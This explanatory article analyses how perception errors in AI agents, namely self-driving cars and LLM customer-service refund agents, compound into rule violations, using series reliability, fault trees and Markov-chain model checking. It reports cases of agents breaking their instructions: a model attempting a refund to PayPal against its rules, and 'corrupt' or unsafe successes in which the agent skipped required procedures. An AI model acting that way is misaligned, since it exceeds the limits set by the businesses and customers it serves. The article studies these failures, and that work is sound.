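# How perception errors compound into rule violations in AI agents

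## Agents, observations and rules

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the information it has received about the world so far. Examples are a self-driving car and a program that uses a large language model to answer a shop's customers, look up their orders and pay refunds. Both get their information indirectly, the car through cameras and other sensors and the program through database replies or screenshots, and some of that information is wrong.

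A perception error is a difference between the true state of the world and the state the agent takes to be true. It can come from a sensor, a misreading or a tool. Such an error can make an agent break a rule it would otherwise have followed. For example, a self-driving car might pass a stopped school bus, or a customer service agent might give a refund to someone who isn't eligible. A single task can involve dozens of observations, and an error can occur in any of them.

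### The agent loop

Engineers usually describe an agent as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, revises its belief about the state of the world, and chooses an action. The action changes the world, which the agent then observes again. "Belief" here means an internal estimate that steers action, and doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. The agent's policy is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next. A run is one complete execution of a task.

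The standard mathematical form of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) write s_t for the true state at step t, o_t for the observation and b_t for the belief. The agent never sees s_t. It combines its earlier belief b_(t−1) with o_t to form b_t, then chooses its action based on b_t. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) models perception, the first step of the loop, as a function Φ, with O_t = Φ(S_t). Φ turns the full state into a partial observation, for example through an image model or software that renders the state as text. An error in Φ can pass directly into the belief, so a policy that would act correctly given any true state can still choose a wrong action.

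In a self-driving vehicle, Φ covers the sensors and the software that sorts their signals into objects such as a bus, a red light or an extended stop arm. It can also include people, such as remote assistants who answer questions when the car is uncertain. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car, which had behaved correctly until it received this false answer, then drove past the bus, which Texas law forbids. There was no crash.

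The case is one of a series, and its causes are not yet known. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that the US road safety regulator had opened a recall query into the vehicles in November 2026. The regulator wants to find out whether an earlier software update fixed a defect that could let the cars pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The regulator has not yet established how many of the incidents began with a misperception.

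A language-model agent that operates a computer perceives the screen by reading screenshots. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its guide to using Claude this way, describes a cycle in which the model asks for a screenshot or a click and the surrounding application carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the model makes no more requests. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for its own models. Perception can fail when the agent misreads small text, for which Anthropic provides a zoom function, or when it doesn't check the screen after acting. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded, and suggests instructing it to take a new screenshot after each step.

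Other language-model agents send requests to software tools and receive text back, without seeing a screen. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the instructions for a simulated bank analyst describe tool results as "the only ground truth available to you". This guards against invented records, but it also gives the agent little basis for questioning a false result.

Most such agents have no separate store for their beliefs. The software appends every action and observation to a growing text, and the model infers the present state from that text each time it acts. The model can infer the wrong state even when the text contains a correct observation. Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases from a text-only household simulation in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed, such as a knife on the table in front of it. They probed the agents with yes-or-no questions and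 found that, on average, the agents still favored the wrong answer after the correct observation. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the text, the agents succeeded markedly more often. The researchers had selected cases with this fault, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is, but it does show errors that better sensors would not fix, because the observations were already correct.

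### A refund agent

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop might have to verify the customer's identity, look up the order and confirm that the customer is eligible before paying. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with nearly the same rules, where the agent must also refund exactly the authorised amount and pass ineligible cases on to someone else. The payment tool enforces none of these rules, so compliance depends entirely on the agent. The tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility, and Mohammadi notes that a real payment interface would do the same.

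Eligibility can depend on a few database fields. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent accepts a matching email and billing address as proof of identity, then finds three entries that each rule out a refund: a risk level of "critical", a "flagged" watchlist status, and internal notes about past refunds.

Suppose a customer's record has only one entry that rules out a refund, the risk level. The agent verifies the customer correctly and finds the right order, but it misreads the risk level as normal, perhaps because it picks up the value from the row above on a crowded screen, or because the tool returns an old copy of the record. It then applies the eligibility rule, concludes that the customer qualifies, and issues the refund. Every step after the misreading would be correct for a customer with a normal risk level, but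 the rule forbids this refund. The same error would not have led to a refund for the customer in the transcript, because the watchlist entry alone would have prevented it.

### Rules, violations and the compliance rate

A rule is a requirement on behaviour that someone can check against a run, such as "verify identity before issuing a refund". A violation is an event in a run that breaks a rule. The compliance rate is the fraction of runs in which the agent never breaks the rule:

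compliance rate = (number of runs with no violation) / (number of runs)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines compliance this way over a whole set of rules, and *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) likewise marks a run as a violation if it contains at least one breach. Suppose the refund agent completes 100 runs of ten checkable acts each, and eight of the runs contain one forbidden act. Then 99.2% of its acts comply, but its compliance rate, which counts runs, is 92%. Because one forbidden act makes the whole run a violation, small error rates matter more as tasks grow longer.

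The measure also doesn't account for severity, so a run with a small overpayment counts the same as one that exposes a customer's private data. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score severity separately. They tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service, using 26 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers through software tools. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. According to the language model that judged the runs, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested.

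Rules differ in how much of a run one has to inspect to check them. Some concern a single act, and checking them requires only the act and the facts it depends on, not the earlier steps. In the retail part of τ-bench, for example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. *Soteria* (2026) writes such retail rules as formulas, including one that allows an order to be cancelled only for one of two stated reasons.

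Other rules concern the sequence of actions. One *Soteria* formula requires the agent to fetch an order's details before changing the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent breaking a rule of this kind. A simulated customer asked to return a camera, and the agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first establishing who the customer was. Opening the order would have been legitimate after an identity check.

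Other rules forbid certain states of the world. For example, the shop may require that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Two 60-dollar refunds on a 100-dollar order can each look proper but together break this rule, so an agent that misses the record of the first refund will break it by issuing the second.

The wording of a rule determines whether a perception error can cause a violation. If a rule requires only that the agent call the identity tool before it opens an order, the agent can satisfy it even when the tool returns the wrong person. Kamath and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires that the identity check has succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer the check identified. Because this rule refers to the state of the world as well as the list of calls, a false identification can lead the agent to violate it.

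Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic so that a computer can check them. A temporal-logic formula makes a claim about a whole sequence of steps. It is built from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent pays a refund" or "the customer is eligible". The operator "always" requires something to hold at every step, as in "always, if the agent pays a refund, the customer is eligible", while "eventually" requires it to hold at some step, as in "eventually the customer receives an answer". *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses this logic to check the recorded runs of agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property of an agent's plan as such a formula, which the finite sequence of steps either satisfies or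 fails.

### Success without compliance, and compliance without success

A task succeeds when the agent brings about the result the task called for, even if it doesn't follow the rules. For example, if the refund agent skips the eligibility check and pays a customer who happens to be eligible, the right person receives the right amount, but the agent has broken a rule. Mohammadi reproduced this case in the simulated support desk and found that the final reply to the customer was identical to the reply in a proper run, so a reviewer who reads only the request and the reply cannot tell the two runs apart.

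A misreading in the other direction can make the agent fail its task without breaking a rule that only prohibits payments. For example, an eligible customer has a normal risk level, but the agent reads "critical" and declines to pay. An agent that refused every request would always comply with such a rule, but it would break any rule that required it to pay eligible customers eventually.

Sah and colleagues split the success rate into a safe success rate, the share of runs that succeed without a violation, and an unsafe success rate, the share that succeed with at least one. The compliance rate is the safe success rate plus the share of runs that fail without a violation.

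Unsafe success is common. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and scored the result and the procedure separately. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, and only 116 of those also met every procedural requirement. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right result, but only 6% also followed the full procedure. A language model judged part of the procedure, and it agreed with an expert on 88% of the runs used to develop it. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but judging errors of that size can't explain such a wide gap. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports "corrupt success" in 27% to 78% of the successful τ-bench runs of three models. Its standard is stricter than a rule about acts, since it also counts false statements to the customer and unanswered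 questions. Both studies count all breaches, whether or not a misreading caused them.

Compliant failure was rare in the one comparison where it can be calculated from Yu and colleagues' figures. Of 120 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 26 met the procedural requirements, and 25 of those also reached the right result. This is probably because many of the rules impose duties, such as giving a notice or obtaining a confirmation, and an agent that gives up early fails those too. Compliant failure should be more common where most of the rules are prohibitions.

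### False beliefs and correct ones

The refund agent that misread the risk level broke its rule because of a false belief. If the customer's risk level had been what the agent believed, the payment would have been proper. An agent can also break a rule while its beliefs are accurate. Kamath and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simulated customer who wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. The model's instructions prohibited this, but it tried to make the refund to PayPal anyway, and nothing in the account of the case suggests that it misread a record or that a tool was faulty. Similarly, five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus during that stop, and any of their drivers who saw the stop arms broke the law with a correct belief.

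An agent may also understand the situation correctly but get the rule wrong. Cao and colleagues distinguished misstated rules from forbidden acts, and in the airline tasks misstatements made up 26% to 48% of the errors they found in corrupt successes, depending on the model. A mistake about what the rule requires is not a perception error, so reading the customer's record more accurately would not fix it.

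An agent's action rarely shows why it broke a rule. A forbidden refund leaves the same entry in the payment log whether the agent misread the risk level, misremembered the rule or disregarded it. Attributing the violation to a false belief therefore requires a record of what the agent believed when it issued the refund.

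## How small error rates add up over many steps

An agent that errs on a few percent of its steps can still make at least one error in most of its runs, because each run has many steps. The series model, a standard formula in reliability engineering, gives a first estimate of how often an agent completes a long task without any error. The compliance rate needs a different calculation, because most errors don't break a rule.

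### The series model

In a series system, as *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines it, the failure of any one unit before the mission ends makes the whole system fail. For an agent, the units are the steps of a run. Suppose that all n steps must be right, that each is right with probability p, and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Then the probability that the whole run is right is

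p × p × … × p = p^n

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would complete only about 36% of its 20-step runs without an error (p^n, with p = 0.95 and n = 20). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model workflows. At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate is 90.4% over 10 steps and 36.6% over 100.

If the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p, is small, the chance of success over n steps, (1 − ε)^n, is approximately e^(−εn). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that (1 − ε)^n never exceeds e^(−εn). The product εn is the average number of errors per run. When it equals 1, the chance of success is roughly 37%, whether the agent takes 20 steps with a 5% error rate or 100 steps with a 1% error rate.

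The formula also gives the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length. At s = 0.5, it is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 steps for p = 0.999, so making errors ten times rarer makes the horizon about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests on short tasks can hide progress because a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can add hundreds of steps to the horizon.

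An agent can take far fewer steps if a larger share of its runs must be free of errors. If that share is 90% (s = 0.9), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) can take only about 10 steps. For 99% of 100-step runs to be free of errors, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

### From errors to violations

The series model gives the probability of a run without errors, which can be much lower than the probability of a run without violations. The refund agent might misread a delivery address while checking whether a customer is eligible, and the refund would still be proper. Using p^n as the compliance rate would count that run as a violation.

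A misreading breaks a rule at a given step only if four things happen:

- The step touches the rule, meaning that the agent's act could break it. The probability of this is the exposure, x.
- The agent misreads the situation, with probability m.
- The misreading changes the act into a forbidden one, with probability c.
- No check catches the act before it takes effect, with probability u.

The probability v of a violation caused by a misreading is the product of the four:

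v = x × m × c × u

Each factor is a conditional probability, so the four factors don't need to be independent, but each must be measured on cases where the earlier conditions hold. For example, m is the misreading rate on steps where the rule is relevant. A vision system that correctly labels 99% of the objects on a road could do much worse on the extended stop arms of school buses, and a calculation about passing school buses should use its error rate on stop arms.

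As an illustration, suppose that 20% of steps touch the rule, that the agent misreads 5% of them, that 40% of those misreadings lead to a forbidden act, and that checks miss half of those acts. Then v = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one violation in 500 steps. Over 100 steps, the compliance rate is 0.998^100, or about 82%. If the agent misread 5% of all steps and every misreading counted as a violation, it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much each factor can matter:

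| What counts as a violation | Probability per step | Compliance rate over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every misreading | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Only misreadings on steps that touch the rule | 0.01 | 37% |
| Only those that also lead to a forbidden act | 0.004 | 67% |
| Only those that also get past every check | 0.002 | 82% |

In this example, 80% of the misreadings on steps where the rule applies are masked, meaning they cause no violation because the agent's action still follows the rule or a check stops it. Even so, almost one run in five contains a violation.

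The number of chances to break a rule depends on the rule as well as on the length of the run. A rule against disclosing private data applies to every message the refund agent sends, so a longer conversation brings more chances to break it. The eligibility rule applies only when the agent pays a refund. If the agent pays once per run, the probability of a violation is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the compliance rate is 99% whether the run has 10 steps or 1,000.

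In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the text that language models write. They object to the formula (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per token (a word or part of a word), because they think a small share of "key" tokens carries most of the risk. Their model gives the k key tokens one error rate and the remaining tokens a much lower one. If k stops growing as the text gets longer, the risk of a serious error levels off too. They built this model from other studies' findings and have not fitted it to data, so it supports the reasoning about exposure but doesn't supply error rates for agents.

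Engineers who estimate these probabilities from records also need to account for exposure, the number of opportunities to fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe tests of self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's cars had driven so much further that Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Leaving autonomous mode isn't a rule violation, but violation counts need the same correction. For the refund agent, engineers would naturally divide the number of violations by the number of refund decisions.

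The formula for v covers only violations that a misreading causes. An agent can also break a rule while its beliefs are accurate, as in the case of the PayPal refund. Let w be the probability per step of a violation with any other cause. The total probability h is then

h = v + w

If w is 0.001 in the example above, h is 0.003 and the compliance rate over 100 steps falls from 82% to 74%. Perfect perception would raise the rate only to about 90%, because w would remain.

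There is some evidence that w can be large compared with v. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the original error in 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up. Only 11% began with a misread or dropped observation, and another 7% with a faulty tool interface. These runs were failed tasks, mostly question answering, rather than rule violations, and a language model classified the errors without a human check of the categories. The percentages may therefore be quite different for rule violations, but they are a reason to include w.

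### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

To use the formula, engineers have to know which component errors can lead to a violation. Two older methods help identify them. Fault tree analysis starts from an event that engineers want to prevent, called the top event, and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the Minuteman missile, according to PTC's *FTA Overview*. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the failures of each component and works up to their consequences.

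A small fault tree for the refund agent could look like this:

- **Top event:** the agent pays a refund to an ineligible customer. This requires all three of the following:
  - The customer is ineligible.
  - The agent decides to pay. Either of these is sufficient:
    - The agent believes that the customer is eligible, because it misreads the risk level, the lookup tool returns an old copy of the record, or the agent opens another customer's record.
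    - The agent has the facts right but misapplies or ignores the rule.
  - No check stops the payment.

A misread delivery address doesn't appear in the tree because it can't lead to this top event. The branch in which the agent has the facts right corresponds to w. An analyst who doesn't trace that branch's causes further would mark it as what IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls an undeveloped event.

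The tree also shows how many events must occur together to cause the top event. A smallest sufficient combination is called a minimal cut set. One such set here is an ineligible customer, a misread risk level and no effective check. Mohammadi's simulated support desk has no such check, so one misreading is enough once an ineligible customer asks for a refund.

The customer in the earlier transcript is better protected because the agent would have to miss all three disqualifying entries. If it missed each one independently 5% of the time, it would miss all three about once in 8,000 cases. But if the agent read a copy of the record from before the shop added the entries, it would miss all three at once, which is an example of a common-cause failure.

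Engineers can assign probabilities to the events in the tree. They multiply the conditional probabilities when several events must all occur, and can add the probabilities when any one event is enough and the probabilities are small. Suppose the agent misreads the risk level in 3% of cases, gets an old record in 1.5% and opens the wrong record in 0.5%. These add up to the 5% misreading rate in the earlier example. Halving the misreadings of the risk level would raise the compliance rate over 100 steps from 82% to about 87%. Preventing the agent from ever opening the wrong record would raise it only to about 84%.

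An FMEA of the same agent would be a table with a row for each way a component can fail. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI systems, with columns for causes, warning signs and controls. Their row on tool failures, for example, lists timeouts and changed interfaces as causes, a sudden rise in tool errors as a warning sign, and health monitoring as a control. If a tool returned an old copy of a customer's record, tool errors would not rise, because the tool would appear to work normally. The refund agent's table would therefore need another row for outdated records, with an old timestamp as the warning sign and a second lookup just before payment as the control.

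Because FMEA starts from components, it can reveal violations that nobody had chosen as a top event. For example, opening the wrong record could also lead the agent to disclose another customer's data. But FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations, which fault trees are designed to find.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, NASA relied for years on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It returned to quantitative analysis only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The handbook includes human and software errors among the events in a fault tree, so a tree for the Austin school bus case could include the remote assistant's wrong answer. Neither FMEA nor fault tree analysis covers failures that the analysts didn't think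 of, which is a serious limitation for agents that can choose among many possible actions.

### Assumptions and the direction of their errors

The calculations over 100 steps assume that violations at different steps are independent, that their probability is constant, and that the agent doesn't recover from an error over time. A more general formula makes none of these assumptions. Let h_t be the hazard rate at step t, the probability that the first violation comes at this step, given that none has come before. Then, as Wang, Wen and colleagues show for failures in general,

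compliance rate = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

This is always true, but it requires a hazard rate for every step. The simpler formula (1 − h)^n replaces them all with one number, so its result can be too high or too low.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps assumes that errors are independent, and sources disagree about whether this makes the estimate of overall success too low or too high. PTC's *Product Rule* considers two components in series that always fail together. If each works 90% of the time, the system also works 90% of the time, but multiplication gives 81%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes the independent formula as an upper bound on success, because an error can make the next step harder.

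PTC holds the average error rate fixed, so if errors cluster in some runs, the other runs must have fewer. The puzzle paper instead starts from a basic error rate and adds the errors that earlier errors cause. These added errors make no difference under the strict series model, because the run has already failed, but they do matter for compliance. A misreading that breaks no rule can still lead to further misreadings, one of which may cause the first violation. Engineers who estimate h only from steps without earlier errors will then overestimate compliance, while those who average over complete runs will tend to underestimate it if violations cluster.

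The bias is clearer for checks, where assuming independence overestimates compliance if the checks tend to fail together. Two checks that each miss half of the forbidden acts let through a quarter of them if they work independently, but half if they always miss the same ones. In the earlier example, the compliance rate would be about 90% in the first case and 82% in the second. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are conditionally independent.

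Some tasks are harder than others, so assuming the same violation rate for every task underestimates compliance. Suppose that one task in ten has a violation probability of 0.02 per step and the rest have none. The average is 0.002, but the compliance rate over 100 steps is about 91%, compared with 82% if every task had the average rate, because the violations are concentrated in a few runs. Differences between the steps of a single run have a much smaller effect if the average covers the whole run.

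Engineers overestimate compliance if the error rate rises during a run and they measure it only near the beginning. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar gap for task success. One model completed 22.2% of long tasks, although its results on short tasks predicted 33.0%. There is no established way to correct for this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found no general, empirically validated theory of how performance declines over long tasks.

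The series model treats every error as final, so it underestimates success when agents correct their mistakes. A correction prevents a violation only if it comes before the forbidden act. If the shop gets an improper refund back the next day, the run still contains a violation. The factor u accounts for checks on an act, but not for the chance that an agent corrects a false belief earlier, in the many steps that may pass before the belief matters.

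Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent's state is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean agent has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated agent has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated agents never recover, about 10% of agents avoid failure for 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% avoid failure. These numbers are also illustrative. The researchers also examined 95 failed runs. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of them but never fully removed the error. Since the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often agents recover in general.

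## From a perception error rate to the probability of breaking a rule

The formula for v includes c, the probability that a misreading turns the agent's act into a forbidden one, and c usually changes during a run. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a mailbox from far away can still correct itself, but the same mistake just before the crossing may leave it no time to stop. Engineers can calculate these differences from a table of how often the perception system makes each mistake, the agent's policy (or controller), and a model of how actions change the world. Together these form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that a run ever breaks the rule.

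### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a perception system reports each possible state when each state is the true one. Engineers run the system on test data with known answers, count the results, and divide each count by the number of test cases with that true state. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the following matrix as an illustration for a car approaching a crossing:

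| The car observes | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Each column of the matrix adds up to 1. When a pedestrian is waiting, the car mistakes them for another object in 2/15 of cases and sees nothing in 3/15, so it is wrong a third of the time. A single error rate would hide the difference between these two errors, which matters because the car slows down for an object and speeds up for an empty crossing.

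### Building the Markov chain

In the example, the road has 65 cells and the crossing is next to cell 57. The car has to follow three rules. If a pedestrian is waiting, the car must stop in cell 56. If no pedestrian is waiting, it must not stop there. It must never stop in an earlier cell. At each step the car moves forward a number of cells equal to its speed, and it can change its speed by at most one.

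The controller treats every observation as true. If it observes a pedestrian, it follows a plan to stop the car in cell 56, or brakes as hard as it can if the car is going too fast to stop there. If it observes another object, it lowers the speed by one at each step until the speed is 1. If it observes nothing, it raises the speed by one at each step up to the maximum. Badithela and colleagues generated the pedestrian plan with software that guarantees the plan follows the rules when perception is perfect. Every violation in this model therefore comes from a misreading, so w, the probability of a violation with any other cause, is zero.

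A state s of the chain consists of the car's cell, its speed, and the truth x about the crossing, which stays the same throughout a run. If C(y, x) is the matrix entry for observing y when the truth is x, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

Pr(s, s′) = the sum of C(y, x) over all observations y that lead the controller from s to s′

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting and the car is travelling at its maximum speed of 10. The car brakes to 9 if it observes a pedestrian (probability 10/15) or another object (2/15), so it brakes with probability 12/15. It stays at 10 only if it observes nothing, which has probability 3/15. Mistaking the pedestrian for another object is an error, but it is masked at this step because the car brakes either way.

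A computer can build the whole chain this way:

1. Take a state and one of the observations the car could make in it.
2. Find the action the controller would choose for that observation.
3. Use the model of the world to find the state that follows.
4. Add the matrix entry for the observation to the probability of moving to that state.
5. Repeat for every observation and every state.

If the controller itself chooses at random, the computer also multiplies each entry by the probability of the action.

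A run fails if it contains even one violation, so engineers often model a violation as an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this in a model of a taxiing aircraft. The probability of being in the absorbing state after n steps is the probability of at least one violation in those steps, and the compliance rate is 1 minus that probability.

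The chain's next state depends only on its present state, so engineers have to add to the state anything else that a rule depends on. If the refund agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an order, for example, the state has to record whether the agent has verified it. Quantities such as distance and angle can take infinitely many values, so engineers usually divide them into a limited number of ranges. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes this workaround and notes that the transition probabilities must still come from data.

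### Computing the probability of a violation

The model checker can work backwards from the end of the run. Let V_k(s) be the probability that the agent breaks the rule within the next k steps, starting from state s. If s is already a violation, V_k(s) is 1. If it isn't and no steps are left, V_0(s) is 0. In all other cases

V_k(s) = the sum of Pr(s, s′) × V_(k−1)(s′) over all next states s′

The checker calculates V_1 for every state, uses those values to calculate V_2, and continues until it reaches the length of the run. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) calls this backward induction and applies it to chains extracted from neural networks that generate sequences. The paper contrasts it with tools that estimate the probability by simulating many runs. The result is exact for the chain, but the chain may describe the agent poorly.

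One case from the car example is simple enough to work out by hand. If the car starts at speed 10, it needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance from cell 1 to cell 56. It therefore has to brake at every step. At speed 1, only the observation "pedestrian" makes it stop, so the probability of stopping in time is 10/15, or 67%. At speed 2, it first has to brake to 1, which it does if it observes either a pedestrian or an object. The probability is 12/15 × 67%, or 53%. Each additional unit of speed multiplies the probability by another 12/15, and from speed 10 it is

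(12/15)^9 × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

Badithela and colleagues print the result as 0.895, but the correct value is 0.0895, so the car stops for the pedestrian in only about 9% of runs. If it had to identify the pedestrian correctly all ten times, it would stop in (10/15)^10, or 1.7%, of runs. Masking therefore makes compliance about five times as likely.

At a maximum speed of 1, the car makes dozens of observations on the way to the crossing, and about a third of them are wrong if a pedestrian is waiting. Only the observation at the last step before cell 56 matters, because before then the car drives at speed 1 whatever it observes. At that step, it stops with probability 10/15, or 67%. With the same matrix as before, the slow car makes more errors in total but is far more likely to follow the rule.

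Engineers usually do these calculations with software. Badithela and colleagues used the model checker Storm, while Watson and colleagues used PRISM, in which the query "P=? [F error]" returns the probability that the chain eventually reaches a state labelled "error". Badithela and colleagues write that such tools have analysed chains with billions of states. They found that, for most speeds, a car that starts at a higher speed is less likely to stop for a pedestrian, because it makes fewer observations before the crossing and needs longer to recover from an error. When there is no pedestrian, the faster car is generally more likely to comply, because it can't stop in response to only one or two false sightings.

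### Why higher recall can lower compliance

Recall and precision are two common measures of a detector, both calculated from its confusion matrix. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports as pedestrians. Precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Engineers can usually raise recall by making the detector report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, but the additional false reports lower precision. Developers of self-driving cars often prioritize recall for safety.

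The car in the example has to stop for pedestrians and must not stop otherwise, so raising recall helps with one rule and hurts with another. The slow car shows the effect most clearly, because its last observation alone decides whether it stops. Badithela and colleagues give formulas that turn a pair of precision and recall values into a full matrix. With a recall r and a precision p, the slow car stops for a pedestrian with probability r. If there is no pedestrian, it stops by mistake with probability r × (1/p − 1) / 2. The table applies these formulas to two invented detectors, assuming that a pedestrian is waiting in one run out of ten:

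| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Doesn't stop otherwise | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 94.5% |
| 99% | 60% | 99% | 67% | 70.2% |

The detector with the higher recall misses a tenth as many pedestrians, but overall compliance falls by 24 percentage points because most runs have no pedestrian and the car now stops by mistake in a third of those runs. With these numbers, the higher recall would improve compliance only if a pedestrian were waiting in more than about three quarters of runs.

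This result depends on the rule against unnecessary stops. Without that rule, the detector with the higher recall would be better no matter how rare pedestrians were. The result also depends on counting every violation equally, although driving past a waiting pedestrian is usually much worse than stopping for nobody. Engineers can avoid combining the two kinds of violation by calculating a separate probability for each rule, as Badithela and colleagues do. In their tests with a maximum speed of 5, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians, and lower precision made it more likely to stop when there were none. They conclude that maximising recall or precision alone can't satisfy all the requirements.

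### Labels that match the planner's decisions

An ordinary confusion matrix for a detector counts objects. If five pedestrians are waiting together and the detector finds three, the matrix shows two errors. But the car has to stop whether there are three pedestrians or five, so the errors don't change what it does. An analysis based on this matrix therefore predicts more violations than would occur.

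*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) replaces the object labels with propositions that the car's planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian". The possible true states of a scene are then only pedestrians, only other objects, both, or neither. When a scene contains pedestrians, the detector is right about them if it reports at least one. The paper also uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre range of distance, so the chain can use the error rates for the distance at which the car makes its decision.

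They tested both changes on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with labelled objects, using YOLOv3, a camera-image detector already trained on a different dataset. Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 found only 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. When they used proposition labels, which count whether an image contains any pedestrian at that distance, it reported one in 27 of the 101 images that did, or 27%. The proposition labels raised the calculated probability of compliance, and separate matrices for each distance roughly doubled it at low speeds, but it remained low.

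*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a later chapter on the same framework, repeats the test with PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes. Its counts also show how much the result depends on the area to which a proposition refers. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector reported a pedestrian when one was there:

| What counts as one case | All distances | Within 10 metres |
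|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 14,884 of 23,500 (63%) | 1,849 of 2,907 (64%) |
| Each 10-metre distance range that contains a pedestrian | 6,243 of 8,349 (75%) | 808 of 1,168 (69%) |
| Each car-width patch that contains a pedestrian | 9,898 of 15,701 (63%) | 919 of 1,410 (65%) |

The detector is the same in every row, but in the chapter's calculations the probability of stopping for a pedestrian was lowest with object labels, higher with patches and highest with whole distance ranges. The figures for distance ranges can be misleading because the laser scans all the way around the car. If the detector finds a pedestrian behind the car and misses one at the same distance in front, the proposition "there is a pedestrian" is still correct for that range, but the car would fail to stop. The patches are about 2.5 metres wide, which prevents most of these accidental matches. They are probably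 the best choice because they match the areas on which a planner bases its decisions.

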